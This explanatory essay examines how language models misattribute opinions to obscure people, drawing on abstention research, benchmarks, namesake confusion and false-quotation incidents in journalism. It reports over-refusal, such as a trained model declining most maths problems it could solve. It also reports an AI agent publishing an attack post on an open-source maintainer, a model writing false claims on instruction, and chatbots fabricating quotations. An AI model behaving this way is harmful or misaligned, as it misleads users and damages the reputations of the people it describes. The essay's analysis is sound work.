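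Their results also cast doubt on the idea that R-Tuning teaches a general skill. After training on factual questions, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test and got 2.4 per cent right. With prompting alone, the same model got 83.0 per cent right, so the tendency to refuse had carried over even to problems the model could solve. The TruthRL model declined only 2.7 per cent and got 84.6 per cent right. The comparison is not quite fair to Zhang and colleagues, because Wei's team used a harsher variant of R-Tuning, which replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" whenever the model had failed a question 256 times in a row.

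Methods from 2026 adapt to the difficulty of each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and its reward for declining is

*r* = (1 − *p*\*) − *P*

Here *p*\* is an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, which developers can adjust with a "courage" factor, and *P* is a penalty that discourages the model from refusing too much. Before the penalty, the reward for declining a question is 0.9 when *p*\* is 0.1 and 0.3 when *p*\* is 0.7. The expected reward for attempting an answer is *p*\*, so answering has the higher expected reward when *p*\* is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) also adjusts to difficulty, without requiring developers to specify how much risk to accept.

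### What recent models do

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic tested the Mythos version, without search, on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers 41 topics. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, higher than every other Claude model except its predecessor, Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

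A score of 0.57 means that at most 21.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, since the right and wrong shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. But under this scoring, one extra right answer cancels out one extra wrong answer. With a penalty of three points per error, Mythos 5.1 would fall further behind Mythos 5. Mythos 5 guesses less often, which may matter more for questions about what real people think than the additional facts Mythos 5.1 gets right.

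A model with high accuracy may still answer wrongly when it should decline. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of declining. Halloway's view of nuclear power is outside any model's knowledge, so the second ranking is more relevant to questions about it. That ranking is still indirect evidence, because the benchmark tests academic and professional knowledge, not the opinions of obscure people.

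Instructions can also override a model's restraint. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote false claims more readily than recent Claude models when a developer's instructions called for it, for example that the moon landing was faked. The model's reasoning described the claims as false but low-harm. An instruction to illustrate an article with expert opinion, like the one Sableman suspected behind his invented quotation, might have a similar effect, though Anthropic's test did not include one.

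### Declining too often

A model that declines every question never misrepresents anyone, but it is useless. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on subjects drawn at random from the public database Wikidata. A typical question gave an actor's name and dates and asked for an overview of about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B declined 56 per cent of the questions, GPT-5 mini 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 49 per cent. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1 declined 0.3 per cent.

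Declining half the questions is excessive only if the model could have answered many of them, so the rates alone do not show that the three highest are examples of over-abstention, as Robertson and colleagues treat them. For both GPT-5 mini and the full GPT-5, 8 per cent of answers failed to match a description of the subject, though the full model declined only 10 per cent of the questions. The smaller model has probably learned about fewer subjects, so many of its refusals may have been appropriate. GPT-oss-20B is a clearer failure because it declined more than half the questions and half of its answers still failed to match the subject.

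A model can decline more questions without giving fewer good answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching answer to 38.8 per cent of the questions. Llama declined 31 per cent and gave mismatched answers to 30 per cent, while Gemma declined 3 per cent and gave mismatched answers to 59 per cent.

The benchmark asks for three facts and gives one point for each correct fact, or one point for declining to answer. An answer with one correct fact and two wrong ones therefore scores the same as a refusal. This scoring is lenient for a description of a real person. Robertson and colleagues also recommend "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer explains where to find reliable information.

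### Hedging instead of refusing

Models would need to refuse fewer questions if they could better distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, suspect that models may never do this perfectly. They point out that confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong.

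In one simulation, a well-calibrated model got 25 per cent of its answers wrong. Cutting that error rate to 5 per cent meant withholding 52 per cent of its right answers. The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Published methods typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.85, the model would still have to withhold about 28 per cent of its right answers, and this loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or above.

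Yona and colleagues therefore propose "faithful uncertainty", in which the model answers but its wording reflects how uncertain it is internally. They count a model as internally uncertain if it is likely to give a conflicting answer when asked the same question again. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60 per cent confidence, and 60 are right. Abstaining would avoid the 40 errors but lose the 60 right answers, while hedging would keep all 100 and warn the user that each may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would not call the 40 hedged errors hallucinations, because they reserve that term for errors stated with confidence.

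Yona and colleagues answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a hedge can apply to one detail, such as a single date in a long text. They are sceptical of another objection, that models may contain a better signal of truth that researchers have not yet learned to read, partly because training models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not teach them to report their hallucinations.

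Training a model to hedge faithfully is also difficult. A fixed set of examples may teach it to express doubt about something it has learned, or confidence about something it hasn't. Similarly, in TruthRL, an extra reward for declining questions that the model had failed before training did not improve the results, which Wei and colleagues attribute to changes in what the model could answer as training went on. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. It would then hedge as much about Halloway's employer, which it might have learned from many pages, as about her opinions, so the farmer could not tell from its hedges which answers the model had learned.

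### Does this carry over to opinions?

The *R-Tuning* and *TruthRL* experiments tested models on facts and reasoning, not on what particular people think. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to questions with clear answers and exclude contested claims. There is good reason to doubt that a model trained to say it does not know on short factual questions would also do so when asked about a person's beliefs.

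First, guessing an opinion often raises a model's score, as it would under the scoring rule that Kang and colleagues used. If 70 per cent of soil scientists hold a view, attributing it to one of them gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points under TruthRL's scores. A target of 0.75, which deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, would discourage that guess. But if 90 per cent held the view, the guess would still gain an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. Raising the target therefore discourages risky guesses, but not unsupported ones that are likely to be right.

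The methods for finding out what a model knows also count correct guesses as knowledge. Suppose 70 of the 100 soil scientists in a training set hold the majority view, and a model attributes that view to all 100. R-Tuning's first version would add "I am sure" to the 70 correct answers, even though the model had no information about any of the scientists. The harsher variant marks a question as unknown only if 256 attempts all fail. If a model answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 5 per cent of the time, the question would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being marked as unknown.

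Checking for consistency does not help either. A model that is guessing a birthday will often give several dates, which shows that it is guessing. Asked for Halloway's view on nuclear power, it may give the same generic answer ten times, in which case *u* is zero and the question counts as known. Faithful uncertainty has the same gap, because it defines a model that would repeat its answer as internally certain. Even an honest hedge such as "I'm about 70 per cent sure that she favours it" could mislead, because it suggests some evidence about Halloway when the figure describes her profession. To hedge well, a model must identify why it is uncertain and choose words that fit the reason, a related problem that Yona and colleagues list as unsolved.

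Some results are more encouraging. R-Tuning models declined nearly all questions about made-up concepts, although those questions were odd in a way that a question about a scientist's views on nuclear power is not. On questions that offer two options, such as which of two things is larger, a model trained with TruthRL got 16.5 per cent wrong, compared with 39.8 per cent for prompting alone and 43.7 per cent for R-Tuning. So a model can learn some restraint even when a guess has a fair chance of being right, at least on questions whose answers a grader can check.

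Developers could have the grader accept an attribution only when the record supports it, so that a lucky guess about Halloway would count as wrong. A guess would then have no chance of scoring, however many soil scientists agreed, and abstaining would be better at any target above zero. Requiring a reason as well as a position would have a similar effect. In the earlier example, adding the reason cut a guess's chance of being right from 70 to 17.5 per cent. Under TruthRL's scores, the fuller guess would lose 0.65 points on average.

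The score for a longer answer depends on whether the grader marks it as a whole or claim by claim. The earlier portrait of Halloway made four independent claims, with a 24 per cent chance that all were right. On average, it loses about 0.52 points if a single falsehood makes the whole answer wrong, as in the simplest version of Kalai and colleagues' framework, but gains 1.6 points if each claim is marked separately. Kalai and colleagues suggest that counting the errors would be natural for biographies, but that would reward a model for adding more generic views unless the penalties were high enough.

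Grading against the record also requires someone to establish what the record contains. One reliable document is enough to establish a birthday. But someone must search everything Halloway has published and every interview she has given before labeling "no recorded view" as the right answer about her and nuclear power. Training on questions about invented people avoids this search, because they have no record, but a model trained only on such questions might learn to decline unfamiliar names and still guess about half-familiar ones. Using a language model as the grader would not remove the need for the search. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct, and a grader could easily accept a view typical of soil scientists as Halloway's own.

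## Namesakes, thin sources and false quotations when a model looks the person up

If a web search returns the 2019 newspaper page, the model can read Halloway's two sentences instead of recalling them. Supplied text can greatly reduce errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Across eight model settings, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent when the models had only the names to go on, and from 0 to 3.4 per cent when the prompt included profiles of both scientists.

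In that test, however, the researchers had already chosen the right two profiles. A chatbot answering the farmer has to find the pages itself, decide which ones are about the soil scientist, separate her view from other people's accounts of it, date that view, and state it no more strongly than she did. If each of these five steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of going right, all five would go right only about 77 per cent of the time.

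### Finding the pages

The newspaper may charge for its archive or block AI programs. A search for Halloway and carbon markets may then return only her three papers, and the model may infer an opinion from them even though they do not state one.

A wider search helps. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects a public expert's work for AI agents to use. It runs eight searches at once, each for a different kind of material, such as essays, talks, papers or interviews. If the searches return more than 25 sources, a language model scores each source by how central it is to the person's public record, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. Halloway has too few pages for that limit to matter, but the separate search for interviews might find the newspaper.

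A search for Halloway's view of nuclear power may well find a survey of soil scientists' views on it. The model can then attribute the group's general view to her and link to the survey, which makes the answer look better supported even though the page does not mention her.

### Telling namesakes apart

Suppose another Berit Halloway works for a carbon broker and has written five columns praising carbon credits. A search for the name returns both her columns and the soil scientist's interview.

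Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested models on this kind of mixture. They built about 36,000 questions from Wikipedia's lists of people, places and things that share a name, and supplied documents about the different namesakes. A complete answer gives the facts for each namesake and makes clear which is which, while a merged answer combines them as if they described one. The documents for one question covered two senators who served a century apart, Joseph R. Grundy and Felix Grundy. Asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 merged the two, replying that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again from October 19, 1829".

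GPT-4 did best, but only about 38 per cent of its answers were complete, or 58 per cent after it saw two worked examples. All the models did much better when Lee and colleagues gave them a single relevant document instead of several, so they could evidently read each page well enough but had trouble telling the people apart.

Those models date from 2023. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, made the task harder by adding irrelevant pages and pages with planted errors. The best standard method, which used Llama 3.3 70B, gave exactly the right set of answers to 32.6 per cent of the questions. Every standard method did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven, so these methods would probably struggle with a scientist who has given one interview and has a namesake who has written five columns.

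Wang and colleagues give each document to a separate copy of the model, so that a lone page isn't lost among the others. The copies then debate their answers, and another copy combines the results. In their example, the method keeps the information from one page about the professor Michael I. Jordan among pages about the basketball player. The method improved accuracy on the AmbigDocs questions by up to 11.4 percentage points, but a large gap remained on their harder set.

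Answers that merge two people can also pass a fact-check. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had models write biographies for 500 shared names, using five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. One biography gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of a different Dick Hanley, who was in American football (1970). A common scoring method, which splits a text into single claims and looks for support for each, rated this biography 100 per cent accurate.

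Chiang and Lee's alternative first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who fits the group best and checks every claim in the group against that person's page alone. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Claims supported by any page | Claims supported by one person's page |
|---|---|---|
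| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept each claim accurate but mixed up the people.

Scholarly databases can mix up researchers before a model reads anything. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) describes how they merge different researchers into one profile. One profile, under the name Wang, was credited with 11 papers a day. Databases also split one researcher into two, especially those who have few co-authors or have changed fields. If Halloway published a fourth paper that was more favorable to credits, it could end up in a second profile, and a model reading only the first would miss her change of mind.

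Checking with a second model gives limited protection against confusing two people. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet judged whether similar author names belonged to the same person. Both were highly confident about seven matches, and six were correct. The seventh joined Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have different given names but share co-authors. The same clue had apparently misled both models, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

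Well-known people can also be confused with namesakes. In 2025 a Google AI summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had mixed his biography with that of another man who shared only his surname. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert and later apologised. CKOM mentions interviews in which MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about the other man. If so, the search found real articles, but the summary wrongly connected them to him.

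Before collecting anything, the *mimeo* program runs one web search and has a language model judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses the right person, or the program stops if no user is present. A chatbot could likewise ask the farmer which Halloway he means. But a single search may return only the broker's columns, and then the name will not look ambiguous.

### Whose view, from when and how strong

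Once the model has the right page, it must still identify who said what. A newspaper article about Halloway also contains the reporter's words, an editor's headline and perhaps a broker's reply. Microsoft's Copilot made an extreme error of this kind when it described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

Reporters do not always catch such mistakes when they check AI-generated versions of their own stories. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a tool that the newspaper company McClatchy uses to produce alternative versions of its journalists' stories. In one version, a sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of assault. The reporters who wrote the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error.

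Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied how AI tools report opinions found in documents. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked three tools five questions, supplying 10, 100 or all 300 documents. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for testimony in one court case, with page numbers. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents, so it was not tested on all 300. One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence.

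Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13 per cent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them. Errors came in clusters, with an average of four in each faulty Gemini response. A few responses contained invented quotations, but most errors were subtler.

In one common error, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, the tools repeated an opinion without saying whose it was. They turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and presented the worries of someone quoted in an article as their own assertions. Hedging with "is seen as" did not help, because it left out who saw it that way. The tools also confidently added descriptions that the documents did not support, such as who a document was for or what a speaker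 intended.

A chatbot could easily make both errors with Halloway. It might change "Nobody can measure what the soil is holding" to "soil carbon cannot be measured", which presents one scientist's judgement in 2019 as an established fact. Or it might write that she was trying to protect small farms from brokers, although the reason she gave was technical. That invented motive would make her sound like a campaigner.

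Hagar and colleagues call their results directional. The results cover one subject, 40 responses and one person's judgements, and the tools tested were mid-2025 versions. The tools differ in their models as well as in how they handle documents, so the study cannot show that citations explain NotebookLM's greater accuracy.

A model can also leave out the date of a statement, for example by writing "Halloway believes" based on a 2019 interview. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer questions about the news and found major accuracy problems in 20 per cent of answers, including invented details and outdated information (EBU, 2025).

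### How two summaries became quotations

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision. A post attacking him by name appeared on the agent's website, and he wrote about the episode on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article with quotations that it attributed to the blog, but Shambaugh had never written them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one that includes the words "Communities built on trust and volunteer effort will need tools and norms".

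Shambaugh noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog was set up to block AI programs. He guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up something plausible. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, later gave a different account, printed in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and wanted exact quotes from the post for his notes. He tried a tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code, but it refused to process the post, which described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. He copied the paraphrase into his notes and then into the article without checking it against the blog.

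On this account, ChatGPT already had the post, so better search would not have prevented the error. The published sentences make general points about AI and do not contain phrases such as "Shambaugh argues", so once they were in a list meant for exact extracts, their wording did not show that ChatGPT had written them. Edwards does not say whether he or ChatGPT added the quotation marks.

Readers noticed the false quotations, and the site took the article down the same day, according to 404 Media. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), published two days later, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". The site apologised to Shambaugh and later fired Edwards, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports.

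Two months later the New York Times made a similar mistake about a famous politician. On 14 April it reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of the opposition Conservatives, as saying in a March speech that members of his party who had joined Carney's should resign that night and stand in a by-election "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left". Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, recounts that a reader looked through the March speeches, couldn't find the quotation, and asked the reporter on social media on 15 April where it came from. The paper corrected the article on 1 May.

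A spokesperson told Cyca's magazine, The Walrus, that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with text it presented as quotations transcribed from the video. The published remark was a summary "incorrectly rendered as a transcript". In this case the tool itself presented the summary as a quotation, whereas Edwards had mistaken a paraphrase for the original.

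The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre gave his "personal opinion" that when a member switches parties, constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, says he did not use the word "turncoats" in that speech. Even without quotation marks, the remark first attributed to him would not have been a good report of the speech, because it replaced an opinion about what voters should be able to do with an insult and a demand for immediate resignations. The note describes the remark as a summary of his views on Canadian politics, so some of it may reflect things he said elsewhere.

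In both cases the real words were available. Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long, and the Times reporter had a link to the video. The false quotations were discovered because Shambaugh read the article about himself and a Times reader searched a politician's speeches. If a farming newsletter invented a remark by Halloway, she might be the only person who could tell it was false, and she might never see it.

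Editing with AI can also introduce false quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) admits that his book about AI and truth contained 26 faulty quotations, despite five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and he believes that it "fixed" some quotations. That may explain some of them, but he also writes that the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words he had attributed to her, which sounds more like invention than polishing. In the same essay he presents an answer from ChatGPT as a clarification of OpenAI's position on truth, although a chatbot's answer is not a statement by the company that built it.

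### False quotations as later evidence

Once a false quotation is published, it can turn up in a search. A model may then quote it accurately, cite the page correctly and still misrepresent the person. The danger is greatest for people with short records. Poilievre has made thousands of public remarks, but Halloway's recorded opinions total two sentences, so one invented sentence would be a third of what a model could find.

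Several false quotations have been published this way. The Poilievre remark stayed on the Times's website for 17 days, and *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that it also appeared in print. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained about a site called News-USA Today in an article that Techdirt republished. The site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. After the EFF contacted the site, it published remarks by a nonexistent executive director.

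After the agent's attack, Shambaugh wondered what another AI program searching the internet would make of it. He then found that a well-known news site had attributed invented quotations to him, including a warning that inaccurate material "can become part of a persistent public record".

None of these accounts describes a chatbot later finding one of the quotations and offering it as evidence. That step is a reasonable inference from how retrieval works. Websites also copy one another, so a false quotation may appear on five pages while Halloway's interview appears on one. A model that treats the pages as independent will count five sources against one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that current methods cope badly with both uneven support and planted errors.

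### Checking the words

The simplest check on a direct quotation is exact string matching. A program searches the source for the exact characters between the quotation marks, ignoring trivial differences such as line breaks and the shape of an apostrophe. If a chatbot quotes Halloway as saying "Nobody can measure soil carbon", the search fails because those words aren't on the newspaper page, and the chatbot must either use her actual words or remove the quotation marks.

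This would have caught the false quotations in the Ars Technica article, because the blog post was available as text. It would also catch a common fault in chatbots' answers about the news. In a BBC test that Press Gazette reported in February 2025, 62 responses included quotations from BBC articles. Eight quotations were altered or missing from the cited page, an error rate of 13 per cent by the BBC's count. Every chatbot tested except ChatGPT had the problem.

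String matching has limits even for direct quotations. It requires a reliable text. The Times reporter had a video and a false transcript, so someone had to listen to the speech. String matching can also reject a faithful quotation that a translator or reporter has reworded slightly. Because editing can alter a quotation, the check has to come after the last edit.

Matching text also does not show that the person said the words. Shambaugh reproduced one of the false quotations on his own blog to disown it. A program that searches the blog for that sentence will find it under his name, and only someone who reads the surrounding text will learn that he never wrote it.

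An accurate quotation can also mislead. "Farmers shouldn't be selling carbon credits" matches the newspaper exactly, but without the sentence that follows it, Halloway appears to object on principle.

String matching can't check a paraphrase, which is supposed to use different words. Counting shared words is not much better, because "Farmers should be selling carbon credits" differs from Halloway's sentence by one word and reverses her view. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, who exactly made the claim, and whether the text supports any description of its purpose or audience. Answering these questions takes a reader's judgement, but a chatbot can make the work easier by linking each claim to the passage behind it, so that the farmer could read Halloway's two sentences in a few seconds.

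He would also have to check that all the passages concern the same woman. A paragraph could combine the scientist's interview with the broker's career and still have a sound source for every sentence, like the biography of Dick Hanley.

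## Measuring whether views are attributed faithfully

Developers normally test a chatbot by asking questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right, but for a little-documented person there are few known answers. The one for Halloway concerns farmland credits in 2019, and anyone with the newspaper page can check a chatbot's answer against it in a minute. For almost every other subject, including nuclear power, the correct answer is "no recorded view", which only a full search can establish.

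Researchers have mostly worked around the lack of an answer key for little-known people's views. They have tested facts instead of views, asked the person to grade the answers, invented subjects about whom any claim must be false, or chosen people and parties prominent enough for an answer key to exist.

### Biographies, one claim at a time

In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, a widely used test of biographies. A model writes a biography, a program splits it into single claims, and the score is the share of claims that a reference text such as Wikipedia supports. "Halloway is a soil scientist from Ohio who opposes carbon markets" contains three claims, each marked separately. Min and colleagues also sorted their subjects into bands from very rare to very frequent, and the share of supported claims was lower for rarer subjects. The merged biography of two Dick Hanleys received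 full marks under this method.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses FActScore's questions with a different grader. OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each biography, and further copies of o3 searched the web to check them in batches of ten. When the models being tested could not browse, OpenAI found errors in 3.7 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 24.2 per cent of o3's. When they could browse, the rates were 1.0 and 5.7 per cent.

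An error rate per claim can make a whole biography look more reliable than it is. If each biography makes 30 claims and errors occur independently, an error rate of 3.7 per cent per claim would leave at least one false claim in 68 per cent of biographies, and a rate of 1 per cent would do so in 26 per cent. In practice errors tend to cluster, so fewer biographies would be affected, but each of those would contain more errors.

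These rates were also measured on the wrong people for Halloway's purposes. OpenAI describes the subjects as notable individuals and gives one rate for all of them, so the figures do not show how GPT-5 does on the rarest band. A grader that searches the web will also find little about an obscure person.

OpenAI has a separate internal test about people, PersonQA, which it describes as a set of questions and publicly available facts. Willison reproduced the 2025 results for three models and noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how obscure the people in the test are.

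| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 would have declined 37 per cent of questions and o3 only 8 per cent. Of the questions each model didn't get right, o1 would have answered 30 per cent wrongly and o3 80 per cent. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, a point Kalai and colleagues make about tests in general.

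BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* gives later PersonQA results for two open models, with gpt-oss-120b hallucinating on 49 per cent of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 53 per cent. The article puts o4-mini at 36 per cent instead of the earlier 48, so scores OpenAI published at different times may not be comparable.

Tests of facts can also miss false attributions. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models for references that supported false scientific claims, and counted a reference as genuine if its title appeared in a database of papers. They note that a model can still attribute a false claim to a genuine paper, but leave that error for others to measure. Under their rule, an answer that cited one of Halloway's papers as proof that farmland credits work would pass, because the paper exists.

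### The person as judge

The person a question is about can mark the answers without a reference text. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, did this in *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026). He sent each model the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in the reply. He writes that he tested 29 models, though his full table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

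Many of the errors were close to the truth. Monperrus received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, or the place as Lille or Bordeaux. Three models' answers included a European research grant he had not won, and Grok 4's included an interest in photography. A stranger would have had trouble noticing these errors. Monperrus also mentions "false advocacy claims" by GPT-4, the only error he lists that comes close to an invented view.

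The ranking is less informative than it looks. Monperrus counted errors without adjusting for reply length, and the longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, which had none. Each model also answered only once, so the two-error difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may be due to chance. Monperrus presents himself as representative of average individuals, but he has a long list of publications and software tools and is much better documented than Halloway.

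Monperrus also tried to automate the marking by giving several models a list of the false statements he had found and asking them to spot these in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5 per cent of them, and 99 per cent of its matches were correct. GPT-4o-mini found 34 per cent, and only a quarter of its matches were correct. Even the best model could find only errors already on the list, so he would still have to read every new model's answers himself.

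For opinions, the person's own judgement is valuable because no document can show for certain what someone privately thinks. But if Halloway favours nuclear power and a model guesses this without evidence, she will mark the answer as correct. She might also mark an accurate report of her 2019 interview as wrong because she has since changed her mind. A tester should therefore ask her, for each answer, whether she holds the view and whether she has ever expressed it in public.

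A further problem is that future models may learn the answers from published results. Monperrus's paper, for example, states his year of birth, the year of his doctorate and his supervisor's name.

### Invented subjects

Questions about made-up subjects can be scored without an answer key. Bang and colleagues used such questions in part of their benchmark, HalluLens. They recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 invented names, and used language models to generate 1,950 invented businesses, events and products. They checked the first group against databases of real names and the second with a web search. Across 13 models from 2024, the average rate at which a model treated an invented thing as real ranged from 7 to 86 per cent.

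GPT-4o's acceptance rate depended heavily on how Bang and colleagues made the names. It accepted 66 per cent of the recombined names and 19 per cent of the invented businesses, events and products. They did not include any people, so the rate for an invented soil scientist might differ from both.

Neither did Jung and Gonen (2026). For *PHANTOMBENCH*, they invented 62,411 terms and names, such as a holiday called "Octave of Florian". They discarded any that appeared in a 2.6-trillion-token collection of web pages, books and papers. One of their sources included real people, whom they removed before recombining the names.

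Their results depended on whether the question assumed that the subject existed. Six small open models hallucinated on 16 per cent of questions about whether the subject existed and 33 per cent of questions about what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer commercial model, showed the same pattern on a subset of invented names, with rates of 9 and 31 per cent. "What does Halloway think of nuclear power?" similarly assumes that she has a view. A tester who asked only "Has Halloway expressed a view on nuclear power?" would probably find fewer inventions than the farmer would.

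Invented subjects are useful only if models treat them much as they treat obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared invented subjects with rare terms and names, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and with common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated how often each of eight models declined four kinds of question in two datasets, which gave 64 rates for each group. The rates for invented subjects correlated at 0.78 with those for rare subjects and at 0.31 with those for common ones. The models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare subjects. For common subjects, they more often assumed that the subject existed and declined only to give the particular detail.

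This is good evidence that a model that often makes up details about things that don't exist will also make them up about obscure things that do. It does not show that the rates are equal, since two sets of rates can be correlated even when one is much higher. The finding may not apply to people, because developers sometimes train models to be more careful about them. Tests with invented people also can't show how a model answers questions about someone whose name it partly recognizes, like the novelist with fifty interviews.

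Counting refusals as successes also hides false claims made elsewhere in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined to describe an invented subject, and 11 of them contained false information about something related. A chatbot could likewise decline to give Halloway's view of nuclear power and then invent one for her co-author.

### Who said this line?

For famous people, testers can use real quotations as the answer key. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with AttriBench, a pair of datasets for testing whether models can name the author of a quotation. They started with 500,000 quotations, whose authors were 82 per cent White and 64 per cent male, and kept only those 5 to 30 words long.

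They then balanced the authors by fame, because accuracy rose with fame in all the models and a less famous group would have scored lower for that reason alone. They measured fame by the number of Google results for each name. For every Black woman in the first dataset, for example, they looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man with similar numbers of results, and took the same number of quotations from each. This produced 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. The second dataset has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Black, White, Asian and Latino authors, and is not balanced by gender.

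Berman and colleagues tested 11 models without web search. When asked directly for the author, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the correct one about 25 to 27 per cent of the time on the first dataset and 21 to 23 per cent on the second. At least six models scored under 10 per cent on both.

Accuracy differed between groups even after the balancing. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first dataset. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for either Latino or Asian authors.

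A possible explanation is that quotations by White authors appear more often on the web together with the author's name. Berman and colleagues checked this for 3,188 quotations in the first dataset by searching for the exact words and the name together. The number of results was similar for all four groups, so this is unlikely to be the main cause. But search results are a rough measure, and they acknowledge that their balancing does not capture fame perfectly.

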